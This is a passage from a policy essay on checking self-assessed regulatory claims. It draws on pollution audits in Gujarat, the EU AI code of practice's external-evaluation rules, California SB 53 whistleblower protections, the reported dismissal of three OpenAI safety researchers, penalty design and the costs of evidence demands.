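The best evidence on independent assessors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

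The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model could help build a weapon. But the experiment is strong evidence that assessors in the same profession give different answers depending on who chooses, pays and checks them. The study of food notices could only suggest this.

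EU policy for the most advanced AI models includes outside assessment, though the company still picks the assessor. Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and the evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

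A company may skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company assesses for itself whether either exception applies, so one that prefers not to be evaluated has a reason to judge its new model similar to an old one or to put little effort into finding evaluators. The Commission can now question those judgments. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

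For some of these decisions, signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often need state-of-the-art methods under its safety chapter, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with less advanced ones. OpenAI left safeguards out of GPT-5.3-Codex because it had found no evidence of long-range autonomy, and that reason would be unlikely to meet the standard.

Evaluators may also see too little to reach a firm conclusion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The code requires "appropriate" access without specifying it, so a company can again decide what the word means. Even METR, which had unusually wide access at Anthropic, could not publish much of the evidence it saw.

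An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex needed an auditor, because the parties disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised. California's legislature has twice considered requiring audits of AI companies. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits from 2026. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill. Under both proposals, companies would have hired their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. A regulator could instead assign auditors and collect the fee from the companies.

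### Rights to complain and to see the evidence

People affected by a judgment have a reason to look for errors in it, which a regulator may not have, and civil society groups can bring cases that are too small for one person to pursue alone. noyb took up one man's dispute with MrKoll at no risk to him. But a right to complain achieves little if nobody has to answer, as the FDA's undecided petitions and the ICO's deleted case files show.

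Under the GDPR, people can take a regulator to court if it does not deal with their complaint or report on its progress within three months. SB 53 gives outsiders no comparable right. The Midas Project published its allegation against OpenAI, but the attorney general did not have to answer it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office about that model's provider. These companies may be useful complainants because they have technical knowledge and a commercial interest in the answer, but they may also depend on the provider.

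Complainants and regulators both need evidence. Legislators can help by granting investigative powers or by placing the burden of proof on the party claiming the exemption. Trade panels do not have the full benefit of either measure. The GATT lets a government withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. In the Russian case, both governments were reluctant to give the panel details of their conflict, and the panel relied largely on public facts.

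That approach depends on the emergency being visible to everyone, as a war is, so it would not work for a private test of an AI model. Even a formal power to demand evidence may need a court to enforce it, as California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests.

### Employees who report a problem

Employees may be the only people who know that a company's account is wrong. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer of frontier models may not punish them for reporting a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. This standard resembles the reasonable belief test, but here it protects the person challenging the company's judgment.

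The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

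Three dismissals at OpenAI exposed a possible gap in this protection. By 2 October 2026, the press was reporting that OpenAI had fired three researchers over the alleged sharing of sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts.

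OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the people it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or the breach in more detail.

Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals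 had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts describe a dispute over the handling of information, but outsiders cannot compare what the researchers shared with what OpenAI's policies allowed. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling such information, since its models can carry out serious cyberattacks and details of its security could help an attacker. But OpenAI both invited METR to investigate and decided which conversations with METR went too far. Evaluators depend on employees speaking candidly, and other employees may now say less even if the dismissals were justified.

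SB 53 may not help the researchers. METR is not on the list of people who can receive protected reports from employees, and the researchers' public letter came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them. The researchers might have a claim if they had earlier reported a qualifying danger to a manager, but the published accounts do not establish that they did. Legislators could add company-appointed evaluators to the list. A written agreement on what employees may show those evaluators, made before the work starts, would also protect a company from real leaks.

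### Penalties that exceed the gain

The EPA estimated that an exemption saves a developer between $472,000 and $886,000 per product, with the higher savings going to loss-of-function plants. If the chance that the EPA detects and proves a false claim were one in ten (an invented figure), then by the earlier deterrence arithmetic the penalty would have to exceed $8.86 million to remove the gain from the most valuable claim.

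American pesticide law limits civil fines for companies to about $25,000 per offence. The EPA would have to prove more than 350 offences to reach that total, which might be possible if it counted each sale as an offence. Its power to stop sales is probably the stronger deterrent, because a developer could lose the whole market for a crop that took years to produce.

In the other cases, regulators have rarely imposed fines that threatened the gain. In November IMY only reprimanded the Swedish search services, and the ICO did not fine the Royal Free. A fine based on turnover, as in the AI Act, grows with the company but is not tied to what a particular false claim earned. Recovering the profit would address this directly. A regulator could also withdraw the right to self-assess from a party that has misused it and require prior confirmation for a few years.

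Large penalties suit clear rules better than vague ones, because large penalties under vague rules can make parties excessively cautious, as Calfee and Craswell describe. Heavy fines are easier to justify for hiding a judgment, failing to register it or falsifying the reasons, since a party knows when it is doing those things.

### What the tools cost

Regulators can misuse the power to demand evidence. In November 2018 Romania's data protection authority wrote to RISE Project, a group of investigative reporters. RISE had published documents linking Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party, to a company under investigation for fraud involving EU funds. The authority asked the reporters how they had obtained the personal data and who had given it to them, which they could not answer without exposing their sources. The letter also mentioned GDPR fines of up to €20 million.

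A regulator could reasonably ask an ordinary company the same questions about personal data. Asking journalists is different because people may stop giving them documents about those in power, and this harm begins with the demand, even if a court would later reject it. This is the strongest argument for the restrictions on the ICO that Leveson criticised. A narrower solution is to let regulators see a publisher's reasoning but not material that identifies a source, and to require a judge's permission for anything more.

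Any tool that makes a party wait has the drawback of delay. The EPA's automatic receipt causes almost none, but it provides no scrutiny. Outside evaluation of an AI model takes time to do well, and the short periods that Charnock and colleagues describe suggest that companies often put their release dates ahead of the evaluation. The right balance between delay and scrutiny depends on whether a mistake can be undone. An authority can order a company to correct a misclassified recruitment tool, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

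Wider access also creates more opportunities for leaks. Evaluators may see security flaws, personal data or research methods that competitors could use. Confidentiality rules reduce this risk, but companies can also use them to hide embarrassing facts. The EPA makes developers justify each item they want to keep secret, which discourages blanket claims. METR's list of the subjects Anthropic would not let it discuss also helps, because readers at least know what is missing.

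Written reasons and certificates can become routine paperwork. A large company's bad decision can be better documented than a local newspaper's good one, which may have no written record at all. Regulators can limit the burden by requiring less documentation where the risk is lower, as the ICO does, but they also need people who can judge what the records contain. American meat inspectors typically could not do this.
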